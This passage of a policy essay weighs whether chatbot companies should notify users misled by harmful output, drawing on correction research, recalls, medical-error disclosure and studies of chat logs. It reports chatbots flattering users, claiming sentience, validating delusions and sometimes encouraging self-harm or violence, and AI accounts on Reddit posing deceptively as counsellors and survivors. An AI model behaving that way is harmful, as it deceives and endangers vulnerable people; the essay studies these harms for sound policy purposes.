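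Suppose misinformation raises a false belief by 10 points and a correction then lowers it by 6, leaving 4. Chan and Albarracín counted the correction's effect as positive and the misinformation's remaining effect as negative, then pooled them. In this example, the simple average of 6 and −4 would be 1 point, although the correction removed most of the misinformation's effect. Chan and Albarracín defend the method as a measure of whether corrections outweigh misinformation. They found that only six of the 52 papers Butler and colleagues reviewed had misread the pooled result as showing that corrections fail.

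In their published reply, Chan and Albarracín (2025) estimate that corrections made people's beliefs more accurate by 0.39 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.28 to 0.50), which is the relevant figure for a notice. This means the average person who gets the correction ends up with a more accurate belief than about 65% of those who don't. Chan and Albarracín also found signs that researchers leave failed corrections unpublished, so the true figure may be lower.

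### What makes a correction stronger

Walter and Tukachinsky identified six factors that affect how well a correction works. Most of them should make a notice about a single wrong dose work better than one about a delusional spiral.

| Factor | Effect on a correction | One wrong drug dose | Delusional spiral |
|---|---|---|---|
| The source of the misinformation issues the correction | Stronger | Yes, if the user sees the company as the source | The user may see only the chatbot as the source |
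| The correction is coherent | Stronger | Easy: give the right dose | Hard: the user has many linked beliefs |
| It fits the recipient's view of the world | Stronger | Usually | Rarely |
| The misinformation seemed to come from a credible source | Weaker | Often | Nearly always |
| The person met the misinformation repeatedly | Weaker | Rarely | Yes, perhaps for weeks |
| Time passed before the correction | Weaker | Depends on how fast the company finds it | Often long |

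Offering an alternative explanation is one way to make a correction coherent. If a news report blames a fire on faulty wiring and then withdraws the claim, readers no longer know what caused the fire. *Exploring factors that mitigate the continued influence of misinformation* describes a common theory that people would rather keep a discredited cause than have no cause at all. It also reports that supplying another cause makes the correction more effective but rarely removes the misinformation's influence completely. *The continued influence effect and situation models* (Hey, Schaper and Bayen, 2026) adds support for the underlying idea that people reason from a mental picture of events that they have only partly updated.

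A user in a delusional spiral needs an explanation for why such a knowledgeable machine agreed with them. A notice could explain that training had made the chatbot too ready to agree, and that the chatbot had no way to check what was happening. A process debriefing would contain the same explanation.

The notice should probably repeat the false claim alongside the correction. In *Sustaining corrected beliefs in false news headlines over time* (2025), corrections that showed the false headline beside the true one worked longest, mostly because people later recognised what had been corrected. *Examining the replicability of backfire effects after standalone corrections* found no sign that repeating a false claim in a correction spreads belief in it, even among people who had not seen the claim before. The benefit of a correction faded with time, so one message may not be enough.

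The tone of a correction seems to matter less than whether it gives a detailed reason. A consensus statement from the American Psychological Association, *Using Psychological Science to Understand and Fight Health Misinformation* (2025), cites evidence that corrections worked equally well whether they were polite or rude, and whether they seemed to come from an algorithm or another user.

Telling people afterwards has also worked better in experiments than warning them beforehand. Walter and Murphy found a correlation of 0.38 for rebuttals and 0.16 for advance warnings, and the general warnings that Greene and Murphy tested had no consistent effect. In *Countering AI-generated misinformation with pre-emptive source discreditation and debunking* (2025), debunking reduced people's reliance on AI-generated misinformation, while preparing them for it beforehand did not significantly help. This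 favours the attorneys general's demand 10, for personal notices, over demand 4, for a permanent on-screen warning. However, a warning is far cheaper and doesn't require the company to detect anything.

### Notices from Twitter and Facebook

Social media companies have sent personal notices to large numbers of users who had engaged with propaganda or misinformation. In January 2018, Twitter announced that it would email 677,775 people in the US who had followed accounts linked to a Russian propaganda operation, or had liked or retweeted their posts (CNN, *Twitter to tell 677,775 people they interacted with Kremlin-linked trolls*, 2018). Less than two weeks later, the company had raised the number to 1.4 million (Reilly, *Twitter Doubles Its Estimates, Saying 1.4 Million Users Interacted With Russian Propaganda*, 2018).

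Twitter sent the emails 14 months after the election that the propaganda had targeted. They described the accounts as "potentially connected to a propaganda effort" (quoted in The Washington Times, 2018). Twitter (2018) said its aims were public awareness and transparency, and acknowledged that the notices would not reach everyone who had seen the posts. It doesn't seem to have published anything on whether recipients changed their minds, so the emails are evidence only that a company can send notices on this scale.

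In April 2020, Facebook began showing messages to people who had liked, commented on or reacted to COVID-19 misinformation that it had since removed. The messages linked to reliable information but did not identify the post, according to VentureBeat's *Facebook to alert users exposed to coronavirus misinformation*, so users would have had to guess which of their beliefs was wrong. Facebook's notices later became more specific.

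In December 2020, Facebook announced in *An Update on Our Work to Keep People Informed and Limit Misinformation* (2020) that it would send personal notifications instead. It said it had researched what people found most helpful. An example from Social Media Today begins, "We removed a post you liked that had false, potentially harmful information". The change is consistent with the experiments, which favour specific corrections. But Facebook did not include this research in the announcement, and people may find a notice helpful without changing their beliefs.

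Both companies could notify many people after a single decision. Once Facebook had judged a post to be false, it could use its records to notify everyone who had liked it, which could mean thousands of people. A chatbot company could do that only when many people had received the same error, such as the same wrong dose for a common drug.

### The secret experiment on Reddit

The best-known case of people learning that an AI system had tried to change their minds happened on r/changemyview, a Reddit forum where people post opinions for others to challenge. Researchers from the University of Zurich secretly ran AI accounts there for about four months. According to The Decoder, the accounts posted 1,783 comments and earned 137 "deltas", which users award to arguments that change their view. 404 Media reported in *Researchers Secretly Ran a Massive, Unauthorized AI Persuasion Experiment on Reddit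 Users* that some of the accounts posed as a sexual assault survivor, a trauma counsellor and a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter.

The researchers eventually told the forum's moderators, who alerted its 3.8 million members one weekend in April 2025, according to *Reddit slams ‘unethical experiment’ that deployed secret AI bots in forum* (Ho, 2025). The moderators' post called the experiment unauthorised and explained its purpose. It was a public announcement, not a personal notice, and most members had probably never read one of the AI comments.

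The announcement was an effective deterrent. Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025) reports that within days the university said the lead researcher had received a warning, though it stood by its approval of the study. Reddit's chief lawyer called the experiment "improper and highly unethical". The university also said that the results would not be published and that it was investigating, according to 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment*.

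It is unknown whether the announcement corrected anyone's beliefs, because nobody seems to have asked the people who awarded the 137 deltas whether they still held their new opinions. They might reasonably have kept those opinions, since an argument can be sound even if its author lied about being a trauma counsellor. The published criticism was mainly about the deception and the lack of consent. Users might react just as strongly to learning that a chatbot had flattered them, although they knew they were talking to a machine.

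The moderators were also independent of the researchers and had no reason to play down what had happened, unlike a company writing about its own product. It might therefore be better for a regulator or another outside body to write some chatbot notices.

### People trust the chatbot that flatters them

A notice about sycophantic output has to persuade a user who probably liked the answer. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), participants trusted a sycophantic chatbot more than a non-sycophantic one, in both its ability and its integrity, although the study found that sycophancy could make users' judgement worse.

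People still tend to prefer a sycophantic chatbot when they can compare it directly with others. In one experiment in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), 500 people had short conversations with three chatbots, one sycophantic, one neutral and one challenging. When they chose which to continue with, 54.6% picked the sycophantic one, more than the third expected by chance. Those who picked it tended to say that it understood them best, but they were no more likely than others to say that it gave the most useful advice. So proving that the advice was bad may not remove what attracted them to the chatbot.

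Flattery can also put people off. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) cites experiments in which a chatbot that was both sycophantic and very friendly lost users' trust because its agreement seemed fake or manipulative. Some people who receive a notice will already have had doubts, so the notice may only need to confirm them.

Surveys may not reveal how users would react to being notified. *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026) points out that what people say they want from AI can differ from what they prefer in use. Many users would presumably tell a pollster that they want to know when a chatbot has misled them, but they might still resent a notice that criticised a conversation they had enjoyed.

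These experiments measured trust in a chatbot but not how a correction changes it. In a direct test, a chatbot would build up a false but harmless belief in participants over several conversations, and researchers would then compare those who received a notice with those who did not. No such experiment seems to have been published.

### Whether a notice could make a crisis worse

Critics could object that a message about dangerous conversations might frighten or humiliate someone who is already unwell. Psychologists debated a similar concern about debriefings in the 1960s and 1970s. Miketta recounts that some feared participants would be angry to learn they had been deceived, and one group thought the discovery might trigger paranoid ideas in people who had not been suspicious before. Researchers use "inflicted insight" to mean an unwelcome discovery about oneself, such as learning that one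 was easily fooled.

The evidence from healthy volunteers is fairly reassuring. In Miketta's experiments, a debriefing improved well-being slightly on average. Stanley Milgram deceived volunteers into believing they were giving a stranger painful electric shocks, and 84% of those who later answered a survey said they were glad to have taken part. But the reactions of students in a laboratory are a poor guide to how someone with psychosis would react, and a good average result doesn't rule out that a few people were badly hurt.

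The danger is clearest for users with paranoid beliefs, who may see the notice as part of the conspiracy. They would be partly right about being watched, because the company has evidently examined their private chats.

This possibility changes the earlier calculation of a notice's net benefit, which counted harm only to unaffected readers. In that illustration, the notice was worth $14 per recipient after costs, and 15% of recipients were affected. An average harm of about $93 to each affected reader would therefore cancel the whole benefit. That is less than 5% of the $2,000 in avoidable harm assumed for each affected user. A small risk of making a severe crisis worse could thus outweigh the notice's benefit to many people with milder problems.

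Silence also has risks, because the user goes on believing what the chatbot said and may act on it. The company's choice is therefore how to make contact, not whether to. Clinicians who treat delusions generally try neither to argue with the belief nor to pretend to share it. They ask about the person's distress, build trust and examine the evidence together over time. A written notice can also avoid arguing with the belief or pretending to share it, as the clear notice about the radio station did. But the company can't listen to the reader through a notice or see that they are becoming frightened, so a trained person should make contact in the most serious cases. If someone seems to be in immediate danger, crisis help should come before the explanation.

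### Whether an attached user would believe the company

A user who loves a companion chatbot, or thinks it has revealed a great truth, may dismiss anything the company says against it. The correction experiments give this objection some support, since trust in the original source and repetition of the misinformation both weaken corrections. Walter and Tukachinsky found that corrections work better when they come from the source of the misinformation. This seems to help the company, but perhaps only if the user sees the company as the source. A user attached to a character may see the company as an outsider trying to silence that character.

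Showing the notice inside the conversation may help here too, since the user already trusts what appears there. The notice would have to be fixed text, because if the chatbot wrote its own apology, the user could argue with it, and a sycophantic chatbot might agree that its original answer had been right. The company should also make clear that people wrote the message, because pretending that the character had changed its mind would deceive the user again.

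Experiments on backfire suggest that people who reject an ordinary correction are usually no worse off than before, so a rejected notice may also do less damage than critics fear. But a user who feels betrayed could switch to another company's chatbot, still holding the false belief. The new company would have no record of the earlier conversations, and the first could no longer see whether its notice had helped.

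## Evidence from product recalls and disclosure of medical errors

A carmaker that finds a dangerous airbag must write to the car's owner, and many hospitals expect their doctors to tell patients about serious mistakes in their care. Both systems deal with bodily injury, and both can offer more than information, such as a free repair or compensation. Owners get about 60% of recalled cars repaired, but when a recall of household goods relies on press releases, consumers act on only about 6% of the products. Hospitals that disclose errors have generally not faced more legal claims as a result, though there is little evidence on whether disclosure makes patients safer.

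### How many people respond to a recall

A US carmaker that finds a safety defect must report it to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the road-safety regulator, and write to the registered owners within 60 days. The repair is free. If it isn't ready, the company sends an interim letter and then a second one when it is. The company also has to report how many vehicles it has repaired, and NHTSA uses these reports to calculate a completion rate:

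completion rate = vehicles repaired ÷ (vehicles recalled − vehicles exported, stolen, scrapped or otherwise unavailable)

NHTSA's *Report on Vehicle Safety Recall Completion Rates* (2025) puts the completion rate for major manufacturers' recalls from 2010 to 2022 at 61% by the fifth quarter of the recall. NHTSA's *Improving Vehicle Safety Recall Completion Rates* (2026) gives 65.8% for recalls from 2012 to 2022. Both figures depend on manufacturers' own counts, which the agency can't verify. The formula also excludes unavailable cars, which raises the rate slightly. If 100 of 1,000 recalled cars are unavailable and the company repairs 549, the official rate is 61%, although 45% of the original cars remain unrepaired.

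Repair rates fall steeply as cars age, because older cars have often changed hands and their owners rarely visit a dealer. NHTSA almost certainly switched two labels in one of its tables, which lists 34% of cars as repaired when the oldest car in the recall was four to nine years old and 63% when it was ten or more. The table below corrects the labels, based on the agency's figures by model year.

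| Recall | Share repaired or otherwise corrected |
|---|---|
| Cars, oldest up to 3 years old | 84% |
| Cars, oldest 4 to 9 years old | 63% |
| Cars, oldest 10 years or more | 34% |
| Cars, repair available within 60 days | About 80% |
| Cars, repair available only after a year | About 50% |
| Household goods, direct notice to buyers | About 50% |
| Household goods, press release | 6% |

The gap between quick and slow repairs suggests that a notice works better when the remedy is ready. Part of the gap may come from the Takata airbag recalls, the largest in US history, which combined parts shortages with very old cars. But delay still helped predict completion in a statistical model that also included the car's age and manufacturer.

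The figures for household goods come from the Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC), whose recalls are mostly voluntary agreements in which the company offers a refund, a replacement or a repair. CPSC's *Recall Checklist*, which the state attorneys general cite as their example of a recall procedure with a proven record, covers letters to consumers, envelopes marked "Safety Recall" in red ink, and monthly reports on participation. The Government Accountability Office's *Consumer Product Safety Commission* (2020), an audit for Congress, found that a quarter of firms had submitted these reports for less than half of the required months.

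The success rate of recalls also depends on which products are counted. *Recall Effectiveness Workshop Report* (Williams, 2018) states that companies corrected 65% of the products in 865 closed cases. That total includes stock still in warehouses and shops, which a company can pull itself. Among products that consumers already had, the rate was about 6%. Similarly, a chatbot company can quickly withdraw a faulty model but can't undo the advice that users have already taken.

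### Direct and public notice

In CPSC's *Recall Effectiveness Workshop Transcripts* (2018), an official reported that consumers corrected about half of the products when the company could contact all or nearly all buyers directly, against 6% when it relied on a press release. But the two groups of products were not alike. Companies tend to have contact details for buyers of expensive or registered goods, and correction rates rose sharply with price, from 4% for products costing less than $20 to about 32% for those costing $10,000 or more. Two recalls of emergency transmitters, which call for help when the wearer is in distress, had very high correction rates. The makers knew who their customers were, but those customers also had an unusually strong reason to want a working device.

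The 6% probably understates how many people made themselves safe. GAO gives the example of a fast-food toy, which a parent will throw away rather than mail back for a replacement. In a study of 32 recalls, CPSC found that about 25% of the people thought to be using the product contacted the company. The 6% could also be too high, because all 865 cases were closed and recalls with a poor response may stay open longer. Direct notice is very likely better than a press release, but these figures don't show how much better it would be for the same product.

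A story from the same workshop shows how direct notice can weaken deterrence. In 2004 a maker of $8,000 bicycle frames discovered a crack and did not want to issue a press release. It had the names of all 425 buyers, so the CPSC let it contact them privately, and the company fixed the frames. The CPSC still allows a more limited announcement when a company can reach virtually every buyer. This rewards companies for keeping good contact records, which helps mitigation, but it also removes much of the embarrassment that might make them more careful next time.

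Direct notice also works only if people receive it. One carmaker found that about 45% of owners with unrepaired cars might not have been receiving its letters. Chatbot companies should find it easier to reach users with accounts, because the person who logs in is usually still the one who had the conversation.

Some of the largest increases in car recall repair rates came from changing who sent the notice. NHTSA reports that letters from state motor-vehicle departments produced repair rates two to three times higher than manufacturers' notices alone. An insurer's joint letter with a carmaker did 350% better than the carmaker's usual messages, and emails from a Virginia toll-road operator achieved completion rates eight to ten times those of other methods. NHTSA attributes much of this to trust, since owners suspect dealers of wanting to sell them something. But toll operators and insurers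 also have more accurate addresses, so the comparisons can't show how much of the improvement came from trust and how much from notices reaching more owners. NHTSA also notes a lack of scholarly research on which recall messages cause car owners to act.

Owners often misunderstood the letters that did arrive. Takata airbags could explode and fire metal fragments into the car, and they had killed 27 people in the US by the time GAO published *Vehicle Safety* (2024). In interviews, many owners thought the airbag might merely fail to inflate, or that a seat belt would protect them. The recall's independent monitor recommended words such as "kill" and "explode" over "defective". That advice is less suited to warning chatbot users about a delusional spiral, because frightening language could make it worse.

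### Recall fatigue

*Recall and Vehicle Characteristics Associated with Vehicle Repair Rates* found higher completion rates for vehicles under multiple recalls. This is probably because owners can get everything fixed in one trip to the dealer, so the finding is only weak evidence that repeated notices do no harm. Still, it is hard to reconcile with severe recall fatigue, which should make owners who have received several recalls less likely to respond.

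In the Takata campaign, manufacturers contacted owners at least monthly by post, phone, email and other means, and eventually repaired almost 80% of the cars, according to GAO. Focus groups suggested weekly contact, and two-thirds of survey respondents wanted several notices a month. Manufacturers also offered loan cars and home repairs, so the reminders alone don't explain the repair rate. Publicity can also help. The American Marketing Association's *Regulating Product Recall Compliance in the Digital Age* (2021) describes research estimating that a digital advertising campaign by NHTSA added 20,712 repairs per recall in its first year, not counting airbag recalls.

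Food recalls are more like the notices a broad chatbot rule would produce, because they are frequent and most don't concern any given shopper. Fortune (2026) reports that in a 2026 survey by the standards organisation GS1 US, 94% of American adults were concerned about how often recalls happen. The share who thought recalls effectively protect public health fell from 85% to 80% in a year. But according to ConsumerAffairs' *Food recalls are making consumers increasingly wary of what they buy* (2026), 67% had avoided an entire category of food because of a recall. That looks more like the overreaction Lenard and Rubin feared after data breaches than like apathy.

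Older surveys support the same conclusion. Food Safety Magazine reports that about seven in ten Americans in 2018 had looked for a recalled food at some point, up from six in ten a decade earlier. Because the question was whether people had ever looked, the figure would tend to rise as they lived through more recalls, even if they responded to a smaller share.

The recall evidence supports only repeating a warning about one serious fault, such as an exploding airbag, not sending 50 warnings about 50 minor faults. A chatbot company could therefore reasonably send several reminders about a dangerous dose. The laboratory research on habituation is the better guide to what would happen if the company also sent a notice about every wrong date.

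### Whether recalls make manufacturers more careful

Vehicle recalls seem to prevent accidents. Bae and Benítez-Silva (2011), in *Do Vehicle Recalls Reduce the Number of Accidents?*, linked US recalls to police accident records and found that a 10% increase in a model's recall rate reduced its accidents by 0.78% to 1.6%. Models with higher repair rates also had fewer accidents in the following years, which suggests that owners' responses matter.

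Evidence on manufacturers' later conduct is thinner but encouraging. In *The Impact of Product Recalls on Future Product Reliability and Future Accidents*, Kalaignanam, Kushwaha and Eilert (2013) followed 27 makes of car from 1995 to 2011. They found that larger recalls were followed by fewer injuries and recalls, partly because the cars became more reliable. Companies may have learned from expensive mistakes, but a make that has an unusually bad year will often have a better one next, whatever its managers do. Every make in the study was also subject to the recall system, so there was no comparison group outside it.

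Companies may also learn less from a recall when they are forced to make it. In *The Role of Volition in Organizational Learning* (2004), Haunschild and Rhee found that carmakers had fewer forced recalls later if their earlier recalls had been voluntary. The reason may be that careful companies are quicker to recall cars voluntarily. But if companies do learn more from voluntary recalls, a chatbot law should reward them for reporting errors before a regulator finds them.

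### Hospitals that disclose their mistakes

Hospitals traditionally responded to a serious error by saying little and waiting to see whether the patient sued. In a communication-and-resolution programme, staff instead tell the patient promptly that something went wrong, and the hospital investigates and explains what it finds. If the care was substandard, the hospital apologises and offers compensation without waiting for a lawsuit.

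The University of Michigan's health system began disclosing medical errors in 2001. *Liability Claims and Costs Before and After Implementation of a Medical Error Disclosure Program* (Kachalia, Kaufman and colleagues, 2010) compares the years before and after the change, from 1995 to 2007.

| Outcome | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| New claims per 100,000 patient encounters, monthly average | 7.03 | 4.52 | −36% |
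| Lawsuits per 100,000 patient encounters, monthly average | 2.13 | 0.75 | −65% |
| Median time to resolve a claim | 1.36 years | 0.95 years | −30% |

Total liability costs also fell by about 59%. The study had no control group, and malpractice claims were falling across Michigan in the later years, so the decline can't all be attributed to the programme. The hospital system employed its doctors and insured itself, which made it easier to admit fault and pay quickly than at a hospital with several insurers.

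A better-designed study found smaller benefits. *Effects of a Communication-and-Resolution Program on Hospitals' Malpractice Claims and Costs* (Kachalia, Sands and colleagues, 2018) compared claims at four Massachusetts hospitals that adopted a similar programme with claims at comparable hospitals that had not. New claims and legal defence costs followed better trends at some of the four hospitals, most other outcomes did not change significantly, and none of the four did worse. The Michigan results probably overstate the benefits, but the fear that disclosing errors would bring many more lawsuits looks unfounded.

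In *Outcomes in Two Massachusetts Hospital Systems*, Mello, Kachalia and colleagues (2017) found that 91% of the events investigated under the same programme did not meet the criteria for compensation. The median payment in the others was $75,000. Only 5% of all the events led to a claim or lawsuit. This part of the evaluation had no control group.

Patients valued the disclosure conversation but often wanted more from it. Moore, Bismark and Mello (2017) interviewed 30 patients and relatives for *Patients' Experiences With Communication-and-Resolution Programs After Medical Injury*. Eighteen had a positive experience overall. Twenty-four had heard nothing about what the hospital was doing to stop the error from happening again, although patients strongly wanted to know. Thirty volunteers can't represent all injured patients, but a chatbot notice could easily avoid this omission by including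 a sentence on what the company has changed.

Whether disclosure prevents injuries is much less clear. The Michigan and Massachusetts comparisons measured claims, costs and delays, and a fall in claims could mean that care became safer or only that patients were less angry. The most relevant result on safety comes from the University of Illinois, where staff filed nearly twice as many incident reports after a disclosure programme began, while claims halved (Lambert and colleagues, 2016, *The "Seven Pillars" Response to Patient Safety Incidents*). More reports give a hospital more chances to fix problems. The increase is also evidence against the worry, raised in the theory section, that a duty to disclose encourages an organisation to look less for errors. However, the Illinois programme made reporting part of a wider effort to learn from errors, and a legal duty alone might not have the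 same effect.

The hospital results also complicate the deterrence argument, because errors in Michigan cost less after disclosure. Lower costs give a hospital less to fear from each error, but also much less reason to hide it.

### Apology laws and the duty of candour

Most US states have tried to encourage openness with apology laws, which stop a patient's lawyer from using a doctor's expression of sympathy as evidence in court. Many of these laws don't protect an admission of fault. They also don't require anyone to investigate or pay.

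Studies of state laws that protect doctors' apologies have found mixed results. *Does Sorry Work?* (Ho and Liu, 2011) compared states with and without the laws and found that they sped up settlements and reduced payments for the most severe injuries. *"Sorry" Is Never Enough* (McMichael, Van Horn and Viscusi, 2019) used detailed data from a malpractice insurer and found that the laws increased both the chance of a lawsuit and the average payment for doctors who don't regularly perform surgery, but had no substantial effect for surgeons. One plausible reason for the increases is that an apology can alert patients to a mistake they would not otherwise have noticed. Both studies had comparison states, but the second had better information on individual doctors, so legislators should not expect a law that only protects apologies to reduce lawsuits against chatbot companies.

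England makes disclosure compulsory. National Health Service bodies have had a statutory duty of candour since November 2014, and other care providers have had one since 2015. When an incident causes at least moderate harm, the provider must tell the patient in person as soon as reasonably practicable, apologise, explain what further enquiries it will make and follow up in writing. The regulator can prosecute a provider that fails to do so, but the maximum fine is £2,500, and prosecutions have been rare.

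Evaluations of England's statutory duty of candour are mostly surveys and reviews without a control group. In the government's *Findings of the Call for Evidence on the Statutory Duty of Candour* (2024), many respondents described poor understanding among staff and inconsistent compliance. People who have had a bad experience are more likely to respond, so the responses can't be used to estimate how often providers comply. No evaluation seems to have established whether the duty reduced harm. England's first ten years with the duty suggest that a clear duty doesn't by itself produce frank conversations when enforcement is weak.

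### What a chatbot company could copy

After a data breach, a company usually sends customers a letter and leaves them to protect themselves, though it may offer credit monitoring. Product recalls and hospital disclosure programmes also offer a remedy for the fault itself, and hospitals investigate the error and give patients someone to talk to. A chatbot company could do all three, but it could offer only the remedy to very large numbers of people.

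The easiest remedy is a correction with one simple next step, like the helpline button suggested earlier. GAO reports that carmakers achieve very high completion rates when they can fix a fault with a remote software update, because the owner has to do very little. An AI company can also update its model remotely, but that doesn't correct what past users already believe. If the full remedy isn't ready, the company could follow the rule for car recalls and send two messages, the first telling the user to stop relying on the answer. Australia reached 99.9% completion in its Takata recall after banning unrepaired cars from registration. A company could similarly lock an account until the user opens the notice, but the user may open it without believing it.

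Having staff contact users personally is practical only if few people qualify. Suppose a chatbot has 100 million users, one in 10,000 has a serious case each year, and each case takes five hours of investigation and conversation. The company would need 50,000 hours a year, or about 30 full-time staff. If a literal reading of demand 10 led to one notice per user per month, it would need about 3.5 million staff to give each notice the same attention. The company therefore has to limit personal contact to cases such as a psychiatric emergency, a serious injury or a long delusional spiral.

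A chatbot company could establish what the user was told more easily than a hospital could, because a saved conversation records exactly what the chatbot said. Finding out what happened next would be harder, because a hospital can examine the patient, while the company can't see what the user did after closing the app and would have to ask. Users might answer an outside clinician more frankly than the company's own staff. Involving one would also help with the problem of trust, which carmakers solved by using another sender's name.

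Compensation is the least likely feature to spread without a law. At the Massachusetts rates, 9% of the 10,000 serious cases would qualify, and paying $75,000 for each would cost the company about $68 million a year. Hospitals can recover such costs because many injured patients already know something went wrong and might sue. Many chatbot users don't know the answer was false, so an honest notice from an AI company could create new claims rather than help settle existing ones early.

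## Chatbot records: who was affected and what they were told

A chatbot company has to find the affected users among hundreds of millions of people before it can notify them, whereas a hospital disclosing an error already knows which patient to call. Researchers have studied records from people who came forward, which show how badly some conversations went but not how common such conversations are. Software that wrongly flagged just 1% of unaffected users could send more than nine in ten notices to the wrong people.

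### What 19 users' chat logs contain

*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) analysed the conversations of 19 users who said, or whose families said, that a chatbot had harmed them psychologically. Many came from the Human Line Project, a support group for such people, and some had already told their stories to journalists. The logs contained 391,562 messages in 4,761 conversations.

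The researchers wrote 28 codes, each describing something a user or a chatbot might do in a message, such as express suicidal thoughts or claim to be sentient. They had a Google language model, Gemini 3 Flash, read every message along with the three before it and score from 0 to 10 how well each code fitted. A score of at least 7 counted as a match for most codes, and at least 9 for codes about harm. To check the model's labels, the researchers labelled 560 messages themselves. The model's labels matched those of the majority of human raters 77.9% of the time. Two researchers also reviewed every message the model had flagged for suicidal or violent thoughts, and kept only those they agreed on.

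| What happened in the logs | How often |
|---|---|
| User showed delusional thinking | 15.5% of user messages |
| Chatbot claimed or implied that it was sentient | 21.2% of chatbot messages |
| Chatbot told the user that they or their ideas had grand significance | 37.5% of chatbot messages |
| User expressed suicidal thoughts | 69 messages |
| Chatbot then discouraged self-harm or suggested outside help | 56.4% of those cases |
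| Chatbot then encouraged or enabled self-harm | 9.9% of those cases |
| User expressed violent thoughts about others | 82 messages |
| Chatbot then discouraged violence | 16.7% of those cases |
| Chatbot then encouraged the violent thoughts | 33.3% of those cases |

One passage in the paper gives 17% as the share of cases in which the chatbot encouraged violence. This may be a mistake, since 16.7% is the share in which it discouraged violence.

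These logs are good evidence that chatbots gave dangerous answers to people in serious trouble, one of whom died by suicide while messaging the chatbot. They can't show that the answers caused the delusions or the death, because the researchers had no medical records and no comparison group of similar users who got better answers. The researchers also left out logs without signs of delusion, so finding such signs in all 19 users isn't evidence about other users.

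A comparison group would also have helped readers interpret the figures on flattery. Moore and colleagues found sycophancy in most of the chatbots' messages (the paper says over 70% in one place and over 80% in another). But one of their six codes for sycophancy covers summarising what the user has just said, which chatbots did in 36.3% of their messages and might do just as often in conversations about everyday tasks, such as filing a tax return.

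The average user in the logs had about 250 conversations and 20,600 messages, so a notice to one of these users might have to cover hundreds of conversations. The clear notice about the radio station, in the section on wording, pointed to only nine. Half of the conversations had 14 messages or fewer, while the average was 82, so a company could start with the small number of very long ones, which probably contain most of the messages.

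### What 185 reports add

*Delusions and Harms Associated With AI Chatbot Use* (Morrin, Soundararajan and colleagues, 2026) has many more cases but much less detail about each. It draws on 185 reports that the Human Line Project collected through its website between August 2025 and February 2026. Users wrote 95 of the reports, and relatives, partners, friends and others wrote the remaining 90. Two raters with clinical experience coded each report, and a third settled disagreements.

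The raters found that 102 reports (55%) described delusional beliefs. In 50 of those, the chatbot had reportedly validated the beliefs. Of all the reports, 57% mentioned social isolation, 33% a relationship breakdown and 17% a job loss. Four described a death by suicide. Raters suspected that 45% of the cases were the first appearance of a mental illness, but they often disagreed about this.

Nobody verified the reports, and the people who sent them were looking for somewhere to report harm. The 55% is therefore a share of those who complained, and the share among all users must be far smaller. The first two raters agreed only 71% of the time even on whether a report described delusions, before the third stepped in. Morrin and colleagues describe the results as an early safety signal and make no claim about prevalence or cause. Both studies drew on the same support group, so some people may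 appear in both, and the reports are not fully independent confirmation of the logs.

About 60% of the reports from relatives and others mentioned a loss of insight, meaning that the person no longer recognised that something was wrong, compared with about 22% of users' own reports. A company that waited for users to complain would therefore miss many of the worst cases. Letting relatives report them could help. The company could then review the conversations and, if it found a problem, contact the user without revealing anything to the relative.

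The reports also give a rough idea of how quickly a notice would have to arrive. In the 84 reports that gave a duration, symptoms had lasted a median of four months. In 2014, US data breach letters reached people an average of 102 days after the breach. A notice that slow would come too late to prevent much of the harm in a typical case.

### How common the problem is

The best-known estimates of how often ChatGPT conversations show signs of crisis come from OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025). Raicu notes in *About Chatbot Psychosis* that OpenAI's chief executive had recently put ChatGPT's weekly users at 800 million, and the totals in the last column are based on that figure.

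| Sign in the user's conversations | Share of weekly users | Number of people |
|---|---|---|
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 |
| Explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million |
| Possible heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million |

Some users fall into more than one group, so the rows can't be added to get a total. OpenAI also warns that its estimates may change materially, because small differences in method have a large effect when measuring something so rare. For example, if the true share were 0.07% and the company's software wrongly counted 0.02% of everyone else, the estimate would be nearly 30% too high.

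The shares are for a single week, and more people would show these signs over a year. If a typical episode lasted four months, as in the reports to the Human Line Project, about 0.2% of users would begin an episode of possible psychosis or mania each year. But the estimates date from October 2025, and newer models may respond better and feed fewer delusions.

OpenAI counted users who seemed unwell, whatever the chatbot had said to them, and this is the main drawback of its count for a notification law. Many of those users would have been unwell without the chatbot. The company reported that an update had cut the rate of answers that fell short of its standards in difficult mental health conversations by 65%, but it didn't give the rate itself. The rate could have fallen from 10% to 3.5% or from 1% to 0.35%, and the number of users who should get a notice would differ tenfold.

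Figures on how people use chatbots tell us even less about how many users were affected. Moore and colleagues report Anthropic's estimate that 2.9% of conversations with its chatbot Claude involve emotional support, advice or companionship. Most of those conversations may do no harm, and a person can also get a dangerous answer in a conversation outside that group, such as one that asks a factual question about a drug.

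### Why most notices could go to the wrong people

Suppose that a company wants to notify everyone in OpenAI's 0.07% group, and that all of them really are affected users. It uses a classifier, a program that sorts conversations into categories, which catches 90% of affected users and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. Among a million users:

- 700 are affected, and the classifier flags 630 of them.
- 999,300 are not affected, and the classifier flags 9,993 of them.
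- The share of notices that reach an affected user is 630 ÷ (630 + 9,993), or 5.9%.

So only about 6 in 100 notices would go to an affected user. The classifier is rarely wrong about any one user, but unaffected users outnumber affected ones by more than 1,400 to 1, so even a low error rate would produce many mistaken notices. OpenAI describes the same difficulty in a footnote, comparing its task to testing for a rare disease.

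The company can adjust the threshold at which the classifier flags a user. A higher threshold produces fewer false alarms but misses more affected users. The error rates in this table are illustrative.

| Threshold | Affected users caught | Others wrongly flagged | Notices per million users | Notices that reach an affected user | Affected users missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 99% | 5% | 50,658 | 1.4% | 7 |
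| Medium | 90% | 1% | 10,623 | 5.9% | 70 |
| High | 70% | 0.1% | 1,489 | 33% | 210 |
| Very high | 50% | 0.01% | 450 | 78% | 350 |

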